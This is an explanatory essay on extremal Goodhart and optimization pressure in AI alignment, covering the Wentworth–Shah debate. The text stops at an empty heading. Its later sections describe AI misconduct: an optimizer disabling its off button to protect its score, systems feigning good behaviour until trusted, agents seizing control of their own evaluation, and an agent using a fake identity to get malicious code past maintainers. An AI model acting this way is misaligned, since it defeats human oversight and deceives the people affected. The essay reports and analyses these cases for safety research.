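# Extremal Goodhart: how optimization pressure turns small concept mismatches into large failures

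## Proxies, concept mismatch and optimization pressure

Extremal Goodhart is one way a measure stops working when people or machines select for high scores on it. The selection reaches extreme cases, where the measure's old link to what it stood for no longer holds. The name comes from Goodhart's law, a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 and that most people know in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what their designers want, took up the law because designers can rarely train a system directly on what they want and instead train it on a stand-in.

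The true goal is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy is a measurable or learned target that stands in for the true goal, and the system has to score well on it. For example, a company that builds a chatbot wants helpful and accurate answers, but judging each answer takes careful human work. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes the usual solution, which is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and to use its predictions as the proxy.

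Suppose a basketball coach wants skilled players but picks them by height alone. Height is a decent proxy for skill among people who try out for a school team. But if the coach keeps widening the search until it reaches the tallest person ever, it will end with Robert Wadlow, an American born in 1918. Guinness World Records' *Robert Wadlow* gives his height as 2.72 m (8 ft 11 in). Wadlow had no sensation in his feet, needed leg braces to walk and died at 22. His height also had a different cause from ordinary tallness. Guinness World Records attributes it to an overgrown pituitary gland, which produced too much growth hormone.

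The coach's rule that taller is better was always wrong about Wadlow, but it did no damage at the school because nobody like him came to the tryouts. This is a concept mismatch, a gap between the concept a system acts on and the one its designers intended, and it includes errors that do not show up in ordinary use. Extremal Goodhart also depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. Choosing the tallest person in recorded history applies far more of it than choosing the tallest of ten pupils.

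In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) quantify both concept mismatch and optimization pressure. They represent human values and the AI's values as two functions over the possible states of the world. In the simplest of their models, the mismatch is a disagreement rate, meaning the share of states, counting each equally, to which the two functions assign different values. Pressure is a number k. At k = 0 the AI leaves every state's probability unchanged, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the states the AI values most. One rule that behaves like this multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × the AI's value for that state), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

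Their small example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches and two trains are approaching. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and at 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The AI agrees about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1.0. If all four outcomes are equally likely at first, the expected value to humans is 0.50. Applying the rule above with k = 1 lowers it only to 0.49, but at k = 10 it is 0.26, and at k = 50 it is below 0.01. The AI's values are the same throughout. However, a disagreement rate doesn't show where the disagreement lies. An AI that valued the crash at 0.1 would also disagree with people about one state in four, but more pressure would make it send both trains straight.

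### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The word "extremal" comes from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms and illustrated each with basketball:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy, so the winner on the proxy is usually not the winner on the goal (the best player of the day stood 6 ft 3 in, and a random seven-footer would probably have been worse).
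- Causal Goodhart: the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal, so pushing up the one does nothing for the other (someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball).
- Extremal Goodhart: cases with an extreme proxy value differ in kind from the ordinary cases in which people observed the link (Wadlow).
- Adversarial Goodhart: optimizing for a proxy gives others with different aims a reason to game it (hopeful players lie about their height).

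*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) made the scheme more formal. A decision-maker has a goal function over possible states but can see only a proxy function, so it permits only states whose proxy value is above some threshold. Raising the threshold is a form of selection pressure. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from this selection among existing states alone. Causal failures require someone to intervene in the world, and adversarial failures require a second agent.

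They also identified two ways extremal Goodhart can happen. One is model insufficiency, where whoever built the proxy fitted too simple a rule to too narrow a range of cases. A straight line can fit the observed data well because the curved terms are small there, but selection then moves to cases where those terms dominate. The other is a change in regime, where the rule may be exactly right for every observed case but a different process governs cases further out. Their example is the relationship between wind speed and altitude, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Wadlow's pituitary gland is also an example of a change in regime. The difference matters in practice because more data from the ordinary range can improve a rule that was too simple, but may not reveal a change in regime.

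Language models show the first route. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) imagine a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model would learn to reward length without limit, and a chatbot optimized against it would drift towards answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length adds nothing. They report that very long answers where a short one would do were a real problem in their other experiments. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same general pattern, in which strong optimization pushes a model's outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, and superficial signs of quality dominate the score there. It treats flattery and long-windedness as two ways of exploiting a single gap between the proxy and the true objective.

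### How the extremal kind differs from the regressional kind

Regressional Goodhart is present whenever a proxy is imperfect, which is to say always. In its simplest form the proxy equals the goal plus independent random error. If both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in the goal is a fixed fraction of the gain in the proxy:

variance of the goal ÷ (variance of the goal + variance of the error)

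When the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, the fraction is 0.8. An option that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 8 points above average on the goal. Options with higher scores are still better on average, so it still makes sense to choose the one with the highest score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, obtain the same behavior without assuming that the error is independent of the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error does. As selection gets harder, the correlation between proxy and goal among the surviving options shrinks towards zero, but their expected goal value keeps rising without limit. They call this case benign, since the proxy stops being a good measure of the goal, as Goodhart's law says, but using it leaves nobody worse off.

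Regressional Goodhart is harmless only while huge errors are rare enough. When the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, an enormous proxy score is more likely to come from an enormous error than from an excellent option. If, in addition, the goal has thin tails and the error is independent of it, the expected goal value stays below some level short of its maximum, however strong the selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to occur with small goal values, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum.

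Extremal Goodhart does not require such error. More selection can produce worse results even with normal distributions, as long as the extreme cases differ in some way from the ordinary ones.

### A worked example

Garrabrant's mathematical illustration shows this turn from help to harm. Each option is a point on a plane, with its proxy value on the horizontal axis and its value for the true goal on the vertical axis. The two values are correlated and normally distributed, but only points within a certain distance of the center exist. This circular boundary represents the limits of what is possible, and it need not follow the correlation among the points inside it.

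Garrabrant gives no figures, so this example assumes a correlation of 0.8, an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both quantities, and a circle of radius 4. Without the circle, points with proxy value u would have goal values averaging 0.8u, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The circle caps goal values at √(16 − u²). At a proxy value of 2, the cap is 3.46, so far above the average of 1.6 that it makes almost no difference. At 3, the cap is 2.65 and starts to exclude the best options. At 3.5, it is 1.94, well below the 2.8 that the correlation alone would predict. At 4, the only point the circle allows has a goal value of 0.

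| Proxy value | Highest possible goal value | Expected goal value without the circle | Expected goal value with the circle | Points scoring at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.46 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 in 47 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 3.5 | 1.94 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 3.9 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | none |

The column without the circle shows regressional Goodhart alone, where the goal lags behind the proxy but keeps rising. With the circle, the expected goal value peaks at about 2.1, near a proxy value of 2.9, and then falls back to the average of the whole cloud. Someone who draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value does best to stop after about a thousand draws. Drawing more leads to overoptimization, where the proxy score still rises while the true goal gets worse.

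The cloud stays the same whether the searcher draws ten points or ten billion. The circle removes only about 0.3% of the points, and the correlation between proxy and goal among the rest is 0.79. A careful tester who compared the two on a thousand random points would report that the proxy was excellent, and would probably not see a single point with a proxy value above 3. Extreme cases are so rare that the proxy can fail badly on them with little effect on the overall correlation.

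The last column can also be reassuring, because getting close to the edge by random sampling takes billions of samples, and many uses of a proxy will never involve that much search. But most AI training changes the system step by step towards whatever scored well before, which can take it to places that random samples from the starting point would practically never reach. We need a measure of optimization pressure to say how far the system has moved.

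### Measuring optimization pressure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, proposed a way to measure optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure is based on the chance that a random pick would do at least as well as the actual outcome, judged by the optimizer's preferences. If the chance is one in 1,024, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimization, since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Each further bit halves the chance. The measure needs a baseline for what would have happened without any optimization, and Yudkowsky concedes that for most real problems nobody can calculate it exactly.

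For language models, the baseline is simply the model before optimization. Researchers mainly use two methods to apply optimization pressure to it. The simpler is best-of-n, which generates n answers to the same question and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. The number n measures how hard the search was. To compare best-of-n with other methods, researchers convert n into KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. KL divergence is the average, over the outputs that the new system produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its old one. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

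Best-of-n does roughly what picking from the top 1/n of the distribution would do, and that would cost log n nats. The standard formula is slightly lower:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this comes to 0.64 nats, for n = 1,000 to 5.9 nats and for n = 60,000 to 10 nats. The scale is logarithmic, so even very large searches have small values. In the example with the circle, the best stopping point is at about 6 nats, and the 2.2 billion draws that bring the searcher to a proxy value of 3.9 amount to only 20.5 nats.

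For several years papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Taking more samples can at most make it produce the better output every time, a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n samples. Long free text usually meets that condition, but short answers from a fixed menu do not.

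The other method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model's way of assigning probabilities to outputs is called its policy. Researchers measure pressure as the KL divergence of the trained policy from the policy it started with. Many training schemes also subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to this divergence, which can limit how far the policy moves. With a practical amount of compute, reinforcement learning can reach a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n. OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with it in tasks such as summarization before the true objective began to fall, and matching that with best-of-n would mean generating some 60,000 answers to every question.

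However, the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization pressure in reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Gao and colleagues measured how the true goal rises and then falls under both methods, and found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or the goal, while a tiny change in the right place can alter behavior a good deal and add almost no divergence. KL divergence therefore works well for comparing levels of pressure within one method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different methods.

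In the example with the circle, harm requires both concept mismatch and optimization pressure. A searcher who draws ten points never notices the circle, and if there were no circle, drawing billions of points would only help. This leaves open whether mismatch or pressure is the main source of risk from AI. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Rohin Shah disagreed about this in the discussion under Wentworth's essay *Alignment as Translation*.

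## Two positions: translating human concepts, or restraining optimization

Wentworth's position starts from economics. When one resource becomes cheap, another becomes the bottleneck, and computing power and information have both been getting cheaper for decades. In *Alignment as Translation* (2020), he asks what would still be scarce if both were free. Software could then run any query on a perfect model of the physical world, down to the last molecule, but people would still need a way to specify what they want. Wentworth calls this an interface, and he expects good interfaces to become the scarce resource.

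People describe what they want in terms like "a healthy oak tree" or "a cure for a disease", not in terms of molecules. A perfect physical model could predict the vibrations in the air when someone says "cat", but nothing in it would connect those vibrations with the animal. It could make its predictions without the concept of a cat, since it already tracks every cell. Someone or something therefore has to translate human concepts into the machine's terms without losing their meaning. Wentworth, who holds this translation view, considers that the central problem of alignment.

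One reader pointed out that nobody can build the all-knowing computer, which Wentworth uses only as a limit that real systems approach. Another expected an AI to think at several levels of detail at once, as people do, in which case it might already have a concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited computing power will often work this way, but their concepts make translation easier only as far as they resemble human ones. He saw no reason to expect a resemblance except where the structure of the world pushes AIs and people towards the same concepts. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation*, a later essay, divides the problem in two and argues that ordinary progress in AI will mostly produce systems that understand human goals at most about as well as people do. The harder part, it argues, is translating those goals into concepts more advanced than any human has.

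### The first translation

Wentworth compares the options to ways of getting English wishes across to people who speak only Korean. Programmers now do the equivalent of translating by hand. Better programming tools would be like a dictionary, but to write the entry for "tree", someone would have to define a tree in terms of low-level measurements, and nobody knows how. Training on examples is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Koreans who don't know they are in a language lesson. Training by reward is like paying them whenever they happen to translate correctly, which requires someone who can check the translation.

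People could have the AI translate human concepts, but they would first have to translate one themselves, the request to translate. Once the AI understood that request, something like "please learn this language", it could learn the other concepts from examples. It can't help translate the request itself, because it doesn't yet know that this is what people want. If that first translation is wrong, everything that depends on it is wrong too.

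This analogy looks dated now that chatbots follow instructions in plain English, but one commenter on the essay had already imagined an AI that understands people as well as another person does, and thought that most of the difficulty would remain. Lawyers and judges understand English and still fight over what laws mean. The commenter wanted something more like a constitution that keeps its meaning after 300 years of pressure from people who would gain by reading it differently.

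### A dangerous tool that optimizes nothing

Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest, asked whether Wentworth meant to drop the idea that a dangerous AI is one that optimizes for something. Wentworth didn't. He said optimization was a sufficient condition for danger, and a very relevant one, but not a necessary one.

Wentworth's counterexample in *Alignment as Translation* is an AI that is dangerous in the way a nuclear weapon is. It has no goal of its own, but it can make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it. It might, for example, be able to design and print a deadly virus, or set off all the world's nuclear weapons at once. Wentworth thought this would end badly if people understood the tool as poorly as they understood the AI of 2020 and it surprised them about as often. He made the same point about missile silos, where nobody wants a confusing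 control panel even though the panel optimizes nothing.

Smaller accidents might give people a warning first. Wentworth gave several reasons why that could fail:

- The AI is so useful that people ignore the risk.
- Engineers patch each error and leave its cause in place.
- A translation may be more likely to go catastrophically wrong than slightly wrong.
- Errors are rare, or they don't look like errors in the low-level data that testers can afford to check.
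- A system that isn't optimizing does not go looking for flaws in its instructions, so the flaws can stay hidden for longer.

The last of these is the most surprising, because it makes weak optimization a disadvantage. A strong optimizer tends to expose a bad specification early, while a tool may work well for years until an unusual request triggers the flaw. But this scenario occurs only if the rare request comes up by chance and the tool's first mistake can't be undone.

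Another commenter suggested keeping speed and creativity apart, as armies and large companies do. A slow, inventive AI would set strategy, fast and simple systems would carry it out, and people would check the messages between them. High-frequency trading already uses fast, rigid programs that shut down automatically when the market moves too far. Wentworth replied that following rules exactly doesn't make a system predictable. The program that runs Python code always follows the rules of Python, yet its results regularly surprise programmers. Trading firms also know which warning signs should trigger a shutdown because they foresaw the problem or because it had already happened to someone. Other firms could learn from Knight Capital, an American trading firm that failed after a software error lasting about 45 minutes in 2012, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI's first big mistake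 if it killed everyone.

Wentworth drew his broadest claim from exchanges like this one, that translation is the piece "that has to be there, in every scheme". A tool without goals needs it, and so do a system that maximizes a numerical target, a chain of command made of several AIs, and a procedure in which people consult other people. This is a good reason to work on translation when nobody knows what kind of AI will be built. It doesn't show that most of the danger comes from bad translation, because a part that every scheme needs isn't necessarily the part that causes most failures.

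### True Names

Wentworth later argued for the translation view in a way that gives optimization a much larger role. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), he considers an AI that learns from people who label outcomes as good or bad. The labelers will sometimes call a bad outcome good. Even if they never do, the AI may learn a target that matches their labels in training but differs from them elsewhere. Wentworth says neither problem is obviously that bad without strong optimization. But an AI that optimizes hard enough for what looks good to people could produce what he calls a Potemkin village world, which looks wonderful but has nothing behind the facade.

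Wentworth thinks it is basically wrong to conclude, as many people do, that every target is an imperfect proxy and will fail under enough pressure. His example comes from electronic security. Engineers want to build a device whose stray radio signals reveal nothing about the signals inside it. They make sure that the two have zero correlation, but a clever eavesdropper still recovers the secret with more complicated statistics, because correlation measures only how well a straight line describes a relationship.

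For example, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio leaks the square of that signal. The leak is 1 whether the signal is −1 or 1, so the signal and the leak have zero correlation. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the signal is 0, and one who picks up a 1 can rule out 0.

The engineers should have asked for zero mutual information, which measures everything that one signal reveals about another. For an internal signal x and a leaked signal y, the formula is:

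mutual information = sum over all pairs of p(x, y) × log [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of the two values occurring together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. This is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one that would hold if the signals were independent. In the example it is 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the internal signal completely. If it were 0, hearing the leak would leave the probability of every internal signal unchanged, so no computation on the leak could extract any information about the internal signal.

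Wentworth calls a formulation like this a True Name, meaning one that keeps working as intended under any amount of optimization pressure. He wants True Names for human values, if values have one, or for a substitute such as "do what I mean". He also wants them for concepts such as "goal" and "optimizer", so that researchers could look inside a trained system and check what it is pursuing.

One reader objected that no real device can have mutual information of exactly zero. Wentworth replied, in the comments under *Why Agent Foundations?*, that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. Suppose a proxy is never wrong by more than 1 point on a scale of 100. It can overrate the chosen option by at most 1 point and underrate the best option by at most 1 point, so the chosen option is at most 2 points worse than the best, however hard the search. The AI at the railway junction,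 by contrast, was exactly right about three outcomes and completely wrong about the fourth. Any amount of optimization pressure is safe if the error is small for every option, but not if it is only small on average. Tiny leaks do still add up if an eavesdropper can take many readings of the same secret.

Mutual information shows that at least one concept has a formulation that survives a determined adversary. But it covers only the channel the engineers thought to include, so someone could still read the device's secrets from its power consumption. "No information leaks" was also close to mathematics from the start, unlike "human values". Wentworth admits that people have solved some problems of this kind without a formal definition. Competitive markets and reputation solved the problem of nail quality long before economists had a theory of markets. But people also got markets and encryption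 wrong many times, often with disastrous results, and without a True Name they could not tell which parts of a working solution were safe to change.

### Shah's case: the undo button

Shah liked the translation view but hesitated to call translation *the* central problem. He said he would probably not argue that AI was a serious risk if mistranslation were the only worry. For example, someone might ask an AI for a cure for cancer, and the AI might mistranslate the request and start a plan that would kill everyone. People would notice that it wasn't doing what they asked and turn it off.

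Shah would then work on two much more ordinary questions: how to give the AI an undo button and how to make it act slowly. He assumed that nuclear power plants have similar shutdown mechanisms, with backups in case one fails. Designers would still have to translate "stop" and "slowly" for the machine, but he thought that was plausibly easier than translating everything people care about.

Optimization defeats these remedies. A system that searches for ways to reach a target will take the button into account, because the button affects whether it reaches the target. Suppose the system scores 90 if it finishes its plan and 0 if someone stops it, and people will stop it half the time. Its expected score is 45. If it first disables the button, using time and effort worth 5 points, its expected score rises to 85. The system will disable the button if it searches widely enough to find this plan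 and chooses the plan with the higher expected score, even if it doesn't fear being switched off or resent its makers.

The optimization view holds that AI is dangerous chiefly because it searches hard for ways to reach a target. The same reasoning undermines testing. Shah's preferred approach was to start an AI on simple tasks that people can check quickly, then give it more freedom as they come to trust it. He noted the standard argument against this approach, which is that it fails under optimization. A system that can predict which behavior will earn it more freedom has an incentive to behave that way until it gets that freedom.

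In a follow-up discussion a few weeks later, Shah also argued that it is very hard to cause human extinction by mistake or by random exploration, so only systems "trying" to cause it needed attention. This is plausible for most machines, since the world is large and people resist being killed. The argument is weaker for Wentworth's virus printer, where one wrong output could do most of the damage.

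Shah also noted that the two views are hard to separate. Someone could argue that an AI capable of large, irreversible changes might plan to start by disabling the undo button. But an AI that makes such plans is already optimizing, so the translation view would again depend on optimization.

### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth first objected to the cost. "Slow" here means slow enough for a person to double-check, and checking makes everything expensive. Customers also want many things that are inherently fast or irreversible. Companies that accepted the restriction would lose business to companies that did not. Shah expected the loss to be fairly small, because people could drop the checks one task at a time as the AI proved reliable, and he thought developers could bear it. Wentworth was more pessimistic and guessed, mostly from experience trying to automate things in industry, that eliminating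 95% of the problems would unlock less than 10% of the economic value, and perhaps less than 1%.

Wentworth then argued that "reversible" is a human concept and needs translating like any other. For example, a backup can undo the deletion of a file, but nothing can undo a stranger reading it. Even with a perfect button, people may fail to press it because they don't understand what the AI is doing. He also doubted that the AI would learn much from acting slowly. If millions or billions of rounds of feedback during reinforcement learning had not taught it the concept, a handful more after its release probably wouldn't either.

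Wentworth conceded that slow and reversible action would make the AI somewhat less dangerous and the translation probably somewhat easier. Shah could therefore fairly say that a small translation is better than a complete one. But Shah's remedy has a weakness that neither spelled out. Once designers write down a definition of "reversible" and give it to a strong optimizer, the definition becomes a proxy. The optimizer will then search for useful actions that satisfy the wording, including ones that no person would call reversible.

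In his most general reply, Wentworth separated what makes AI dangerous from what makes alignment hard. He said the danger comes from extreme capability, which strong optimization is one way to get, while the difficulty of alignment comes from translating human concepts. He thought Shah was looking for ways to make AI less dangerous without aligning it, mainly by limiting what it can do, and Shah agreed. Wentworth expected such limits to run into the same two difficulties, because the abilities that make an AI dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable, and deciding which abilities count as dangerous also requires translating human concepts.

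The distinction removes part of the disagreement, because a person can consistently believe that optimization makes the problem dangerous and that translation makes it hard. The remaining disagreement is about the practical question of whether limiting the danger would make people safe enough while the translation problem stays unsolved. Shah guessed that slow, reversible action would remove about 95% of the problems, and Wentworth thought that most of the risk lay in the other 5%.

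The two positions also overlap. How hard a concept is to translate depends on how accurate the translation has to be, and according to the True Names argument, accuracy matters because of optimization pressure. A rough definition of "nail" is good enough for a shopper, but it failed in Wentworth's version of an old story about a Soviet factory, which made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails and huge lumps of steel when they rewarded the weight.

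### How their views have changed

Shah had claimed that testing and reversibility would be enough if translation were the main problem, but he revised his position within weeks. Wentworth had argued in the follow-up discussion that if most of the risk lies in rare cases, fixing problems as they appear cannot remove it. Shah found this somewhat persuasive. He now doubted that people could eliminate most of the risk of AI making stupid mistakes, some perhaps bad enough to cost lives, but he still thought they could eliminate the risk of an AI competently working against humanity.

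The two also had different goals. Shah described his proposal of testing and reversibility as much more about not losing than about winning. Wentworth wanted AI to both avoid catastrophe and create enormous value, and he saw translation as the main obstacle to doing both. An AI that has to wait for a human check at every step might meet Shah's goal but not Wentworth's.

Wentworth's emphasis has changed more than his priorities. In 2020 he argued that a tool could be dangerous without optimizing anything, and in 2022 that a bad proxy becomes a serious problem once optimization acts on it. These claims are compatible, since he had always counted optimization as one sufficient cause of danger. His yearly plan for alignment still puts human and machine concepts first. *The Plan* (2023) gives his main focus for the past few years as natural abstraction, the hypothesis that different minds learning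 about the same world arrive at largely the same concepts. He sees understanding it as a bottleneck on many routes to safe AI, much as he had said of translation.

In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) writes that the plan has not changed much since earlier editions. Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then look for a good target among those concepts and "Retarget the Search", or redirect the AI's own search process towards it. The plan keeps the optimizer but gives it a better target, whereas Shah's undo button and slowness were meant to make a system with a bad target survivable.

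### Christiano's warning in 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, has since come to see the worry about optimization as much more urgent. He gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, and *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the text. He opened by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which he called the most important sentence. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody, including the president of the United States, could stop them.

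Christiano thought that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hoped the real figure was much lower, because he did not expect them to go that fast, but he called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic responses from governments. He also said that all such numbers are subjective opinions with no quantitative model behind them. His own estimates had risen quickly. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

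The mechanism he fears begins in training. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the lecturers warned that training rewards models for getting high scores, not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, summarizes their argument as that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

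Christiano gave two incidents from 2026 as examples. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site. When the software's maintainers blocked it, the agent used a fake identity to persuade them that the code was acceptable.

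These cases are directly relevant to Shah's undo button because in both, a system pursuing a task treated a human check as something to get around, as the optimization view predicts. But both fall well short of a takeover. According to Wiblin's summary, the agents in the Hugging Face case did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control.

Paul Christiano claims that such an incident could snowball until nobody could reverse it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people doubt this. Mowshowitz accepts that taking over the grading can be the best option for a system with a hard enough task, and that protecting this position could then lead to seizing more power. But an AI might also collect its reward and stop there, or people might notice in time.

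An Anthropic experiment gives some reason to think that learned cheating stays within limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to solve honestly. The resulting model cheated eagerly on other graded tasks. But it did no worse than the normal model on requests unrelated to hacking or grading. It also refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, though the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

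Christiano's warning also involves a translation problem. The score was supposed to measure how well the model helps people, but it doesn't. Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced the lectures, said at the event that producing answers people like differs from pursuing the goals they intended. If the score fully captured those goals, cheating would lower it, and a model that searched harder for a high score would find better ways to help.

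## The combined view: harm depends on mismatch and pressure together

The combined view is that each side has described one part of the same risk. How dangerous a system is depends on how far its concepts are from the intended ones and also on how hard it searches. The argument has five premises:

1. For some of the options open to a system, the proxy it pursues differs from the true goal.
2. Some of those options are disastrous by the true goal, and the proxy rates them above all the good ones.
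3. Such options are rare, so a weak search seldom comes across one.
4. A stronger search covers more options, or stranger ones, and is more likely to find a disastrous one and choose it.
5. Nobody stops or reverses the choice in time.

The chance of disaster therefore grows with both the mismatch and the pressure. Improving the proxy or weakening the search reduces that chance, as long as the other stays fixed.

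Premise 2 requires a specific kind of mismatch, in which the proxy overrates something terrible, as the AI at the railway junction overrated the crash.

### The fragility of value

The argument goes back to Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail. Human value has many components, and he thought that losing just one could ruin everything.

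Yudkowsky imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom. It would look for new experiences only as long as the search was useful, then repeat the best one forever. Another mind would want the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but wouldn't care whether they were about anything real, so it would feel that it had made a great discovery without making one. In his last example, a mind without consciousness would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. He said he didn't know whether this last case was possible, and that only some losses of this kind would destroy all value.

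The missing value does so much damage because the mind is so powerful. A person who never got bored might play the same song all afternoon and do little harm, but the mind Yudkowsky describes uses everything it can ever reach in space to repeat one experience.

*Value is Fragile* relies mostly on examples like these. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed a more general argument, which is a form of extremal Goodhart. Suppose an AI's values are close enough to human values that the two mostly agree within a small search space. Extreme optimization searches a much larger space, where the agreement breaks down. We then can't infer anything about an outcome's value to humans from its being the best by the AI's values, so we should expect it to be about as good as a random outcome. If the options are all possible arrangements of the universe's matter and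 energy, a random one is worthless.

In the circle example, too, the expected goal value at the edge fell back to the average of the whole cloud. The harm depends on how good that average is. A random answer from a well-trained chatbot is usually decent, so a proxy that carried no information about how good the highest-scoring answers are would waste effort but seldom cause a disaster. A disaster requires either that the average option is terrible or that the proxy favors bad options, as it did at the railway junction.

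Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the two sets of values stop being correlated. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) offer one possible case from moral philosophy in *No Easy Eutopia*. Some philosophers think that wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, others that it consists of getting what you want, and others that it includes goods such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these theories have similar practical implications today, because money, education and health help people according to all three. But an advanced civilization that could design new kinds of beings might fill the world with machines that feel bliss but have no friends or knowledge. This would be wonderful according to the first theory and an enormous waste according to the third.

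### A model with rare bad plans

A simple model shows how the two factors combine. A system draws n plans at random and carries out the one that the proxy rates highest. A fraction e of all possible plans is disastrous, and the proxy always rates these above the others. The system therefore avoids disaster only if none of its n plans is a bad one. Each plan is harmless with probability 1 − e, so all of them are harmless with probability (1 − e)^n:

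chance of disaster = 1 − (1 − e)^n

| Share of plans that are disastrous (e) | 100 plans examined | 1 million | 10 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one plan in a million is disastrous, a system that examines 100 plans runs only a 0.01% risk. The risk rises to 63% with a million plans and over 99.99% with ten million, even though the proxy is the same. Someone who tested the proxy on a thousand random plans would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

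As long as the risk is small, it is almost exactly e × n. Doubling the number of plans examined therefore doubles the risk, unless e falls by half. To keep the risk at 1%, e can be about one in 10,000 for a system that examines 100 plans, but only about one in 100 million for a system that examines a million. If e is exactly 0, the risk stays at 0 however many plans the system examines.

The change from safe to disastrous looks small on the KL scale. By the best-of-n formula, examining 100 plans is 3.6 nats of optimization pressure, and examining ten million is 15.1 nats.

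Random testing is a weak defense. To be 95% confident that e is low enough to keep the risk at 1%, testers would have to check about 300 times as many random plans as the system will examine and find no bad ones.

The model also covers Wentworth's dangerous tool, which optimizes nothing. It corresponds to n = 1 because it carries out the first plan that comes up. Its risk per request is e, which is small but not zero, so it adds up with use. A tool that handles a million separate requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has the same 63% risk as an optimizer that examines a million plans for a single request. The main practical difference is that the tool reaches that risk more slowly, so people have more time to notice smaller accidents and fix their cause.

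### What the model assumes

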